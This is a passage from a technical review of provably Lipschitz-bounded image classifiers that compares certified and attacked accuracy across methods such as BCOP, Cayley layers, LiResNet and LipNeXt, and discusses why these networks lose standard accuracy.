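Training the same network twice, once with a provable constraint and once with a heuristic one, would show how much accuracy a network loses when its bound must be proven. Two detailed comparisons, by Li and colleagues and by Trockman and Kolter, come close to this test, but nearly all their networks satisfy a proven bound, including those that use a form of spectral normalisation. The comparisons therefore mainly measure how accuracy depends on the method used to enforce the bound, and only one baseline has convolutions with no bound.

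### What a fair comparison needs

The networks should share an architecture, a dataset and a loss. The loss matters because it can trade standard accuracy for larger margins, so one network may look more robust than another only because its hinge loss had a larger target margin. Trockman and Kolter therefore call a layer meaningfully better only if it improves both standard and robust accuracy. If it improves one and worsens the other, the two layers may be at different points on the same trade-off.

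Robust accuracy should be reported both under attack and as certified, because the two measures can rank networks differently. Li and colleagues compared their larger BCOP network with a 1-Lipschitz network by Qian and Wegman on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Both networks classified about 98.7% of the unperturbed digits correctly. At a radius of 1.58, their accuracies under projected gradient descent (PGD) attack were also nearly equal, at 86.38% for the BCOP network and 86.86% for Qian and Wegman's, but their certified accuracies were 56.37% and 42.13%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 56% and 86% for the BCOP network and between 42% and 87% for Qian and Wegman's. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which network is more robust.

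For other networks, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are close. The smaller BCOP network of Li and colleagues had 50.01% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51.26% accuracy under a PGD attack. If the attack used the same radius as the certificate, 36/255, the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are about 1.3 points apart.

An attack must be strong enough for its result to be informative. Trockman and Kolter used ten-step PGD and the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection by Croce and Hein. Both of these gradient attacks adjust their step sizes automatically. One increases the cross-entropy, and the other uses differences between scores, so it doesn't fail merely because the network is very confident. A BCOP network that kept 67.29% accuracy under PGD kept only 64.62% under AutoAttack. Comparing one network's PGD accuracy with another's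 AutoAttack accuracy could easily reverse their ranking.

A heuristic network has no certified accuracy until someone computes a valid upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and that accuracy depends on how tight the bound is. Gram iteration, described earlier, is one way to bound each layer. Delattre and colleagues also list a closed-form bound by Araujo and colleagues that is fast and valid with zero padding, but precise only for convolutions with a single input or output channel.

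### Four ways to satisfy the same bound

Li and colleagues trained two architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The small one has two convolutions and two fully connected layers, with about 215,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. The large one has four convolutions and three fully connected layers, with about 2.5 million. They changed only the convolutions, keeping the hinge loss and the 200 training epochs fixed. They tried three learning rates, and the same one worked best in every experiment.

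They also held every method to a Lipschitz constant of 1. For spectral normalisation, they divided each kernel by the estimated norm of its convolution operator, whereas GANs usually use the norm of the reshaped kernel. The experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost by using division to obtain a bound, not how a classifier with GAN-style normalisation would perform.

The table compares division by the operator's norm with BCOP. The radius is 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

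| Dataset and network | Standard accuracy, division | Standard accuracy, BCOP | Certified accuracy, division | Certified accuracy, BCOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 96.86% | 97.54% | 42.95% | 45.84% |
| MNIST, large | 98.31% | 98.69% | 53.77% | 56.37% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 62.18% | 64.53% | 48.03% | 50.01% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 67.51% | 72.16% | 53.64% | 58.26% |

BCOP was better in both respects in all four cases, so its lead can't come from trading one for the other. It also outperformed reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation and singular value clipping on both datasets and both architectures. If ten rounds of power iteration left some norms slightly above 1, the certified accuracies for division are slightly too high and BCOP's real lead over it is larger.

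On CIFAR-10, the gap in certified accuracy was 2.0 points for the small network and 4.6 for the large one. This is consistent with small singular values shrinking differences at every layer, since the large network has more layers. But on MNIST the gap was slightly smaller for the large network, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

The MNIST certificates also depend on the target margin in the hinge loss used for training. That target was 2.12, which corresponds to a certified radius of 1.50, below the test radius of 1.58. An image that only just reached the target would count as uncertified, and increasing its margin further would not reduce the loss. On CIFAR-10 the target was 0.707, which corresponds to a radius of 0.5, well above the test radius of 0.141, so the CIFAR-10 results are the better test.

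Dividing by a looser bound lowers accuracy far more than dividing by the true norm. In another experiment, Li and colleagues divided the reshaped kernel by an easily computed overestimate of its norm, and then by the kernel width to be safe. With this constraint, the large CIFAR-10 network reached a standard accuracy of 56.75% and a certified accuracy of 43.40%, both lower than the small network's 58.82% and 44.65%. The overestimates multiply from layer to layer, so extra layers can reduce accuracy overall.

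Dividing by the operator's norm was nevertheless competitive with older ways of obtaining a proof. Wong and colleagues, who designed the large architecture, had trained it by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Their network certified 50.60% of CIFAR-10 images at the same radius, and their best residual network certified 51.96%, compared with 53.64% for the normalised network. Spectral normalisation is a reasonable basis for a provable network if one normalises the right matrix and knows its norm accurately enough.

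### A second run of the same comparison

Trockman and Kolter repeated the comparison on the large CIFAR-10 architecture, using the implementations of Li and colleagues for the older layers. They used a learning rate that rises and then falls linearly, and they tried five learning rates for each layer. The results for the same two methods changed noticeably:

| Convolutions | Standard, Li and colleagues | Certified, Li and colleagues | Standard, Trockman and Kolter | Certified, Trockman and Kolter |
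|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the operator's norm | 67.51% | 53.64% | 71.69% | 55.71% |
| BCOP | 72.16% | 58.26% | 75.11% | 58.29% |
| Lead of BCOP, in points | 4.65 | 4.62 | 3.42 | 2.58 |

BCOP still led, but its advantage in certified accuracy shrank by almost half. The division method gained about two points of certified accuracy from the new training, while BCOP gained almost nothing. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from the training schedule rather than a limit on what a normalised network can represent. Trockman and Kolter chose the learning rate with the best test accuracy instead of using separate validation images, which makes all the figures slightly optimistic but shouldn't favour one layer much.

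Their own Cayley layer reached 75.33% standard and 59.16% certified accuracy. Reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation was close behind, at 74.47% and 57.50%, although it leaves most singular values well below 1. At 1, 2, 3 and 6 times the base number of channels, BCOP led reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation by only 0.6 to 1.0 points in certified accuracy.

To test whether the remaining differences came only from a different trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, Trockman and Kolter lowered the Lipschitz bound of the Cayley network to 0.85. If the hinge target stayed at 0.707, this is the same as aiming for a certified radius of 0.59 instead of 0.5. Standard accuracy fell to 74.35%, about the same as with reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation, while certified accuracy rose to 59.99%. At equal standard accuracy, the Cayley layer thus led by about 2.5 points in certified accuracy, a much smaller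 advantage than the histograms of singular values might suggest.

The Wasserstein estimates rank the layers in the same order as certified accuracy does. Trockman and Kolter added a Cayley critic to Li and colleagues' frozen-GAN experiment, described earlier. They trained it once at each of four learning rates and reported the highest estimate, 10.72. They compared this with the highest estimates from all the earlier runs, which were 10.08 for BCOP, 9.18 for reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation and 7.50 for division. Taking the highest is legitimate because higher estimates are better on this task.

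It makes sense that the two tasks agree, because a Wasserstein critic and a certified classifier both have to separate two sets of images by as much as the bound allows, and both do worse if the layers use less than the permitted slope. The differences are much larger on the Wasserstein task, where BCOP's estimate was 34% higher than division's. A classifier only needs a large enough margin for each image, and many images are far enough from the other classes to reach it with less than the full slope.

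### When attacks reverse the ranking

In the comparison above, the Cayley network had more certified images than the reshaped-kernel network but lower accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 36/255 (65.13% against 66.10%).

The reversal was clearer when Trockman and Kolter trained the networks for standard accuracy and accuracy under attack instead of certificates. To do this, they normalised the input images by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The standard deviations are about 0.25, so the division stretches distances by a factor of up to 4.1 and raises the proven Lipschitz bound on the whole network from 1 to 4.1. A certificate at radius 36/255 then requires a margin of 0.82 instead of 0.20.

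| Convolutions, with normalised inputs | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 80.14% | 60.63% | 36.92% |
| Cayley | 79.87% | 62.02% | 38.67% |
| Cayley, with the bound multiplied by 0.85 | 79.55% | 62.67% | 41.97% |
| Reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation | 79.65% | 65.16% | 34.67% |
| Division by the operator's norm | 78.66% | 64.90% | 36.29% |

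Compared with the first set of networks, the Cayley network's standard accuracy was 4.5 points higher, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.1 points lower, and its certified accuracy was 20.5 points lower. If the hinge target was still 0.707, certified accuracy fell because the loss stopped rewarding larger margins before they reached the 0.82 required for a certificate. Most of the images that lost their certificates probably became only slightly easier to attack.

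Division by the operator's norm did worse than BCOP in all the certified comparisons above except one near-tie in this last table, but here its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.3 points higher. Singular value clipping did equally well, at 64.92%. The standard deviations over five runs were at most 0.72 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A different trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness can't fully explain it either, because the scaled Cayley network had practically the same standard accuracy as the reshaped-kernel network and still did 2.5 points worse under attack.

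Trockman and Kolter suggest that the reshaped-kernel networks were harder to attack because their slopes were lower near the test images. Using a search similar to an attack, they estimated local slopes of 2.25 for the Cayley network, 1.92 for division by the operator's norm and 1.87 for a variant of reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation. The proven bound was 4.1 for all of them. Lower local slopes can make a network harder to attack without improving its certificate, which is calculated from the proven bound.

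This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the local slopes come from a search that may have missed steeper regions. The possible ranges for true robust accuracy also overlap, from 34.67% to 65.16% for the reshaped-kernel network and from 41.97% to 62.67% for the scaled Cayley network. A better attack or proof could still show that either network is more robust.

Trockman and Kolter see some support in their results for earlier findings that hard constraints may not perform as well as softer ones. They count both reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation and penalty terms as soft constraints, but their experiments test only the former. Reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation is soft only in that it doesn't make the convolution orthogonal, since the layer still has a proven norm of at most 1. The results are therefore evidence that orthogonality is unnecessary for withstanding attacks at this radius,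 but they don't show that a norm bound is unnecessary.

### A network without bounded convolutions

For one baseline without a Lipschitz bound, Trockman and Kolter replaced the convolutions of their nine-layer residual network, ResNet9, with ordinary ones and kept the fully connected layers orthogonal. They used no adversarial training. The accuracies are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10, and the attacks had a radius of 36/255.

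| Convolutions in ResNet9 | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.22% | 70.86% | 68.20% | 14.6 s |
| Cayley | 81.70% | 73.77% | 71.17% | 43.9 s |
| BCOP | 80.72% | 73.27% | 70.50% | 48.0 s |
| Reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation | 80.06% | 73.37% | 71.01% | 45.7 s |

The network with ordinary convolutions had 7.5 points higher standard accuracy than the one with Cayley layers, but 3.0 points lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The Cayley constraint halved the accuracy lost to the attack, from 21.0 points to 10.5, but the ordinary network's higher standard accuracy made up for most of that difference. The ordinary network also trained three times as fast, and a comparison with equal training time might have favoured it more.

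Trockman and Kolter credit the orthogonal fully connected layers for how well the network with unbounded convolutions withstood the attacks. These layers can't bound the whole network's Lipschitz constant, because the convolutions before them can stretch distances by any factor. They may still have helped, but the hinge loss may have too, since it stops rewarding larger scores once the margin reaches its target. We can't separate the two effects, because the paper gives only the training time for a network whose fully connected layers are also ordinary. The small radius of 36/255 also makes the task easier. The network with unbounded convolutions already lost twice as many images at that radius, and would probably fall further behind at a larger one.

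Trockman and Kolter didn't compute a certified accuracy for the ordinary network, because it would have required a more sophisticated way to bound each layer. A rough calculation shows how demanding such a certificate would be. An image with a margin of 0.707, the hinge target, counts as certified at 36/255 only if the network's bound is at most

0.707 / (1.414 × 0.141) = 3.5.

In a chain of eight convolutions, the product of the norms stays below 3.5 only if their geometric mean is at most 1.17. Skip connections would make the limit stricter. A loss that rewards much larger margins would relax it, but not by much. A margin of 10 allows a bound of 50, or a geometric mean of 1.63. Nothing in particular keeps the norms this low when training with ordinary convolutions.

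GAN-style spectral normalisation would limit the layer norms, but possibly not enough. If each of eight 3 by 3 convolutions reached the worst-case norm of 3, the network's Lipschitz bound would be 6,561, and certification would require a margin of about 1,310. The actual norms may be much closer to 1, so certified accuracy could range from zero to respectable.

### Separating a constraint from adversarial training

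Most of the empirical robustness in the literature comes from adversarial training, which makes the effect of a heuristic Lipschitz constraint harder to measure. Trockman and Kolter cite a ResNet50 that Augustin and colleagues trained adversarially with additional unlabelled images. Its accuracy was 91.08% on clean images and 72.91% under attack at a radius of 0.5. The best Cayley network, a wide residual network, had 82.99% clean accuracy and 73.16% under attack at a radius of 0.141. The adversarially trained network had nearly the same accuracy under attack at 3.5 times the radius, and its clean accuracy was eight points higher.

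The architecture, data and training all differ, so this comparison isn't fair in the sense used above. But the gap is so large that the architecture and the extra images are unlikely to explain all of it. Adversarial training is clearly the stronger method if the only goal is to withstand known attacks.

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* combines spectral normalisation with adversarial training. Delattre and colleagues note that it runs only one round of power iteration to save time. Measuring what normalisation contributes requires four versions of the network: with neither method, with each method alone, and with both. If normalisation helps only in combination with adversarial training, it may be helping the robustness learned on training images carry over to test images. If it also helps alone, it is probably reducing the network's slope around the test images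 directly.

Networks trained with gradient penalties need particular care in testing, because the penalty can shrink the loss gradient that many attacks follow while the scores still change steeply. Those attacks may then miss a nearby adversarial example. Attacks on the score differences avoid this problem, as do attacks that use only the network's decisions. Trockman and Kolter found that decision-based attacks added nothing to the gradient attacks on their networks, but they could find more adversarial examples when a penalty flattens the loss around the images.

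### Do provable networks lag behind heuristic ones?

*Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* states in its abstract that the performance of provably 1-Lipschitz networks "often significantly lags behind that of heuristic methods" for enforcing Lipschitz constraints, and presents its own methods as a way to reduce the gap. Li and colleagues made a milder claim in 2019, writing that heuristic methods such as the gradient penalty had been successful in practice and that similar success was hard to achieve with a proven bound.

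The claim in *Improved techniques* doesn't specify a task or a kind of accuracy. The introduction cites spectral normalisation and WGAN-GP for their success in stabilising GAN training, but the quality of generated images is weak evidence of a classifier's accuracy. The main results compare the new provable networks only with earlier provable ones, so they show that the paper's methods improve provable networks but don't measure the gap between provable and heuristic methods that the abstract mentions.

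The claim is probably right for standard accuracy. The ordinary ResNet9 was 7.5 points more accurate than the best provable version of the same architecture. Its convolutions are unconstrained, so 7.5 points is the most a heuristic method could recover, but the comparison doesn't show how much spectral normalisation or a gradient penalty does recover. Either method should lose little of the 7.5 points if its constraint is weak, but may lose most of them if it is strong.

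For Wasserstein estimation, by contrast, the results of Li and colleagues favour orthogonal layers, which gave the highest estimates. Normalisation gave the lowest, even though it normalised the full operator. Heuristic critics have a further disadvantage on this task, because without a known Lipschitz constant their estimate may be too high or too low.

A heuristic network can't lead in certified accuracy until someone computes a bound for it. Its result then depends on whether training took the bound into account. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues described earlier, a penalty on the computed bound did about as well as orthogonal layers. WGAN-GP's penalty doesn't act on such a bound.

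Whether provable or heuristic methods have higher empirical robust accuracy depends on the heuristic. Adversarial training does much better than the provable networks, but it isn't a Lipschitz constraint. Without adversarial training, the network with ordinary convolutions scored three points lower than the Cayley network at a radius of 36/255.

A comparison across papers suggests that 1-Lipschitz networks lag only slightly behind that baseline, if at all, in true robust accuracy at this radius. LipConvnet-5, the shallowest network with a nonlinear head in *Improved techniques*, had a certified accuracy of 67.13%. The ordinary ResNet9 kept 68.20% under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is at most 1.1 points above what is proven for LipConvnet-5. The networks of Lai and colleagues have a certified accuracy about ten points higher than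 the ordinary ResNet9's accuracy under attack, but they were also trained on generated images.

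## Why do provable networks lose standard accuracy, and how much?

Provable networks lose much less standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on harder datasets. An ordinary wide residual network, a 2016 design, classifies about 96% of CIFAR-10 and 81% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and ResNet50 reaches about 76% on ImageNet with its original training. The best provable networks trained on the same data reach 85.0%, 57.4% and 57.0%, which is about 11, 24 and 19 points lower. Adding generated training images reduces the gap to about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100. These provable networks are also much larger, with between 256 million and 2 billion parameters, compared with fewer than 40 million for the ordinary networks.

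### Results since 2019

Until 2023, published deterministic l2 certificates were mostly for small images. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced a residual network called LiResNet and reported what was, to their knowledge, the first deterministic certified accuracy on ImageNet. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) developed it into LiResNet++. The largest networks so far are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

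The unmarked rows in the table are roughly comparable, although their architectures and losses differ. An asterisk marks a network that isn't directly comparable because it was trained on generated images, is much smaller or larger than the others, or has certificates that aren't fully proven.

| Dataset | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Radius | Parameters | Generated images |
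|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BCOP, 2019* | 72.2% | 58.3% | 36/255 | 2.5M | No |
| CIFAR-10 | LipConvnet-5, 2022 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 36/255 | Not stated | No |
| CIFAR-10 | LipConvnet-10, 2022 | 79.6% | 66.8% | 36/255 | Not stated | No |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet, 2023 | 81.3% | 66.9% | 36/255 | 49M | No |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet, 2023* | 82.1% | 70.1% | 36/255 | 49M | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet++, 2023* | 87.0% | 78.1% | 36/255 | 83M | Yes |
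| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 36/255 | 68M | No |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet with BRO layers, 2025* | 87.2% | 78.3% | 36/255 | 68M | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 36/255 | 64M | No |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026* | 85.0% | 73.2% | 36/255 | 256M | No |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026* | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 | 512M | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | LipConvnet-25, 2022* | 51.6% | 39.3% | 36/255 | Not stated | No |
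| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet, 2023 | 55.2% | 38.3% | 36/255 | 49M | No |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet++, 2023* | 62.1% | 50.1% | 36/255 | 83M | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 2025 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 36/255 | 68M | No |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 53.3% | 41.3% | 36/255 | 64M | No |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 2026* | 63.6% | 55.2% | 36/255 | 512M | Yes |
| ImageNet | LiResNet, 2023 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 36/255 | 86M | No |
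| ImageNet | LiResNet++, 2023* | 49.0% | 38.3% | 36/255 | 83M | Yes |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 2025 | 49.3% | 37.6% | 36/255 | 86M | No |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 2025* | 52.3% | 40.7% | 36/255 | 86M | Yes |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026* | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 | 2B | No |
| ImageNet | LiResNet, 2023 | 18.8% | 14.2% | 1 | 51M | No |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026* | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 | 2B | No |

The introduction of *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* gives 79.57% standard and 67.13% certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, but these figures come from different networks, LipConvnet-10 and LipConvnet-5 respectively. The size of the ImageNet LiResNet is uncertain because its own paper gives 86 million parameters and the LipNeXt paper gives 51 million.

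Between 2022 and 2026, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.1% to 81.7%. In the unmarked rows it rose only to 71.2%, and standard accuracy rose by about two points. Most of the gain in certified accuracy therefore came with larger networks and generated images. At nearly equal size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points higher on CIFAR-100, but its standard accuracy is slightly lower on both.

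### Loose bounds

If the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is higher than the true value, training has to constrain the network more than robustness requires. Residual blocks can cause this problem. A block x + g(x) has the bound 1 + Lip(g), which is tight only if, in the direction g stretches most, its output changes in the same direction as its input. If g(x) = −0.5x, for example, the block halves every distance, but the bound is 1.5.

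LiResNet places its activation, MaxMin, after the block instead of inside it, so g is a single convolution. The sum x + g(x) is then also a single convolution, whose kernel is that of g with 1 added at the centre for each channel. Estimating the norm of this convolution directly gives 0.5 in the example.

Hu and colleagues compared this design with a plain chain of convolutions and an ordinary residual network, using the same loss and 256 channels for all three. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255.

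| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Changing the block adds five to six points, which is good evidence that loose bounds limited ordinary residual networks. Plain networks also got worse with depth, but they have no residual sums to bound, so the cause there was more likely optimisation.

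Loose bounds also keep provable networks from using attention, which many of the strongest ordinary classifiers use. Hu and colleagues tried versions of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant, but the resulting transformers certified fewer images than LiResNet. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

But orthogonal networks with MaxMin activations also lose standard accuracy, although their bounds are much tighter. Loose bounds can explain why some architectures do poorly, but not the gap that remains when the bounds are tighter.

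### Too little capacity

Provable networks may lose accuracy because robust classification needs larger networks. In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues cite a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth decision boundary takes about d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the number of input dimensions (3,072 for CIFAR-10). But provable networks were small, because the usual ways to make convolutions orthogonal need so much memory and computation.

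LipNeXt was designed to remove this obstacle. Its optimiser updates orthogonal weight matrices directly instead of computing them from free parameters. An ordinary gradient step would leave an orthogonal matrix X no longer orthogonal, so the optimiser turns the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix A and replaces X with X exp(A), which is orthogonal because exp(A) is. SOC uses the same exponential but needs about a dozen terms of the series, because it builds the whole layer this way. In LipNeXt, A is only one small training step, so I + A + A²/2 is accurate enough when A is very small, and larger steps use one or two more terms.

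The truncation errors accumulate, so once per epoch the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

Each block of the network then works as follows:

1. Add a learned number for each pixel position, the same for all channels.
2. Multiply the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and leave the remaining three quarters in place.
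4. Multiply by the transpose of R and by a second orthogonal matrix, then add a bias.
5. Replace three quarters of the resulting channels with their absolute values.

None of these steps can increase a distance. After the last block, the network pools each channel by taking its l2 norm over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz. The shifts are essential because only they let pixels exchange information before the pooling. Without them, certified accuracy was 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

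### Is LipNeXt convolutional?

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions with one input channel, one output channel and circular padding. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The published proof has a gap, and the theorem fails if the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, on a circular signal of three pixels, a kernel with weights −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 preserves every distance. The conclusion is right for the small kernels that networks use. In one dimension, shifting a kernel of width k by k − 1 pixels makes the first weight of one copy overlap the last weight of the other, with no other overlap. The rows of an orthogonal operator are perpendicular, so the product of these two weights is zero and at least one of them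 must be zero. Removing it and repeating the argument leaves a single nonzero weight.

With several channels there are many more orthogonal convolutions. Steps 2 to 4 of LipNeXt together compute one with a cross-shaped 3 by 3 kernel, although the paper calls the network convolution-free. If E is the diagonal matrix that selects one of the five groups of channels in step 3, then RᵀER is a symmetric projector, like those in BCOP. The kernel has one such projector at its centre and one at each arm of the cross, all multiplied by the second orthogonal matrix. BCOP's pair [P, I − P] is the same construction with two groups.

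LipNeXt is therefore poor evidence against convolutions. It suggests that a restricted kind of orthogonal convolution can scale to very large sizes if the optimiser keeps its matrices orthogonal, though nobody has yet shown how to do this for a general convolution kernel.

The LipNeXt paper also doesn't compare its largest networks with ordinary orthogonal convolutions at the same size, and there are practical reasons for that. Lai and colleagues had to remove layers from networks with Fourier-based convolutions other than BRO to fit them into memory. BRONet has to train with complex numbers, for which common software lacks efficient low-precision formats. On eight H100 processors, an ImageNet epoch took 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million parameters and 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion.

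### What the extra parameters bought

Larger LipNeXt networks were more accurate on ImageNet. In tests with 400 of the 1,000 classes and a radius of 1, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The wider network has about 16 times as many parameters, so certified accuracy rose by a little under two points per doubling of parameters. Extra depth helped much less. Going from 32 to 128 blocks at a width of 2,048 added only 0.6 points.

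On the full dataset, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 40.3% to 41.2%. BRONet reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated images, so LipNeXt leads by half a point at this radius with 23 times the parameters. It leads by 4.7 points in standard accuracy. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, but it is about 40 times larger.

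On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised standard accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, standard accuracy kept rising and certified accuracy fell. They attribute the fall to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones.

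In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) tested capacity directly by trying to overfit. They trained a convolutional network with CPL layers and a fully connected network with AOL layers on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without augmentation and with a loss that encourages large margins. Both networks fitted the training set robustly, and the fully connected one had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. Both did much worse on test images.

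Too little capacity therefore can't explain the shortfall on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert add that their networks have only enough capacity for the current training set, and that a much larger set would require larger networks. Capacity probably does limit the networks on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, because both accuracies were still rising with width.

### The choice of large margins

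The choice of loss function has a large, direct effect on standard accuracy. Prach and Lampert designed one architecture that reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending only on the loss function. The 93.2% is within about three points of the ordinary wide residual network's accuracy, so features that provable networks usually lack, such as max pooling, are not necessary for high accuracy on this dataset.

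Training for robustness at a larger radius also lowered LipNeXt's standard accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter network once for a radius of 36/255 and once for a radius of 1, with hyperparameters suited to each. Standard accuracy was 57.0% with the smaller radius and 41.0% with the larger one.

A person can still recognise a dog in a photograph when the pixels are altered by a hundredth, so it isn't obvious why a network has to choose between accuracy and robustness.

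### Too little data

Prach and Lampert argue that robust classification needs far more training data than ordinary classification, and they prove it for an artificial example. Each input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, and a tiny last coordinate. The label is an arbitrary function of the large coordinates, as if chosen by a coin flip for each combination. The sign of the tiny coordinate always equals the label.

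An ordinary classifier can use the tiny coordinate alone and always be right. A robust classifier can't use it, because an attacker can set it to zero, so it has to learn the label of every combination separately. For d = 23 there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training points cover at most 1.2% of them. Any method can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%, even though the complete table of labels would be a perfectly robust classifier.

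Real images are not coin flips, but CIFAR-10 has something in common with the example. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on only some of the 3,072 components:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Result on test images |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | About 72% | 43% standard accuracy |
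| All but the first 512 | About 2% | 85% standard accuracy |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% standard accuracy |
| First 16 and all after 512 | About 74% | 86% standard accuracy, 35% robust accuracy |

An ordinary network can classify most images from faint patterns that make up 2% of the variance. When trained on the 16 strongest components, it fits over 99% of the training set but generalises poorly.

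A short calculation supports the claim that a robust classifier can't use the last 1,024 components. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an image has a total variance of about 3,072 × 0.25² = 192. If these components hold only 0.02% of that variance, two typical images are about 0.28 apart in them. A classifier that separates the images using only these components can certify both up to at most half that distance, or 0.14, which is very close to 36/255.

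The calculation supports the claim less well for the components after the first 512. They hold 2% of the variance, so two typical images are about 2.8 apart in them, which would leave room for ten times the usual radius. Low variance alone therefore doesn't make these components useless to a robust classifier, although the differences between classes may be much fainter than the images themselves. The last row of the table is better evidence for the claim, because robust learning failed on data from which ordinary learning succeeded.

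Prach and Lampert also measured the effect of data by training on subsets of the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets, so every run used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. Convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well after long training, whereas convolutions are a great advantage in ordinary classification.

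If the trend continued from the 61.7% above, certifying 90% would take nearly six more doublings, or about 2.5 million images. It would probably take more, because the curve has to flatten as it approaches 100%, as it did on MNIST.

### Generated images

Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images, are an easy way to get more training data. For LiResNet, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on the original training set, so they added no outside photographs. The table shows the change in percentage points when a network also trains on generated images.

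| Network and dataset | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-100 | +0.3 | +3.2 |
| LipNeXt with 256M parameters, CIFAR-10 | +3.2 | +6.0 |
| LipNeXt with 256M parameters, CIFAR-100 | +4.7 | +7.1 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | +3.0 | +3.1 |

Standard and certified accuracy both rose in every case, so the extra data improved the trade-off between them. At the larger radius of 108/255, LipNeXt's gain in certified accuracy was greater on CIFAR-10 (11.6 points) but smaller on CIFAR-100 (5.3 points). With generated images, larger networks also became useful again. Doubling LipNeXt to 512 million parameters then raised standard accuracy from 88.2% to 92.7% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7%.

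How a network uses the images also matters. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* breaks down a rise from 70.0% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10. Extra fully connected layers and better ways to make layers orthogonal contributed 5.6 points, and a better procedure for using generated images contributed the other 2.5. On ImageNet, the improved network and two million generated images together added 3.3 points, but the paper's overall comparison doesn't separate their effects.

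A lack of training data is the best-supported explanation for the shortfall on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but adding generated images is an imperfect test of it. The images come from a model that itself learned from the training set, and they may help partly by smoothing out that set's peculiarities. Their benefit probably can't grow indefinitely, as Brau and colleagues caution.

### A trade-off in the task itself

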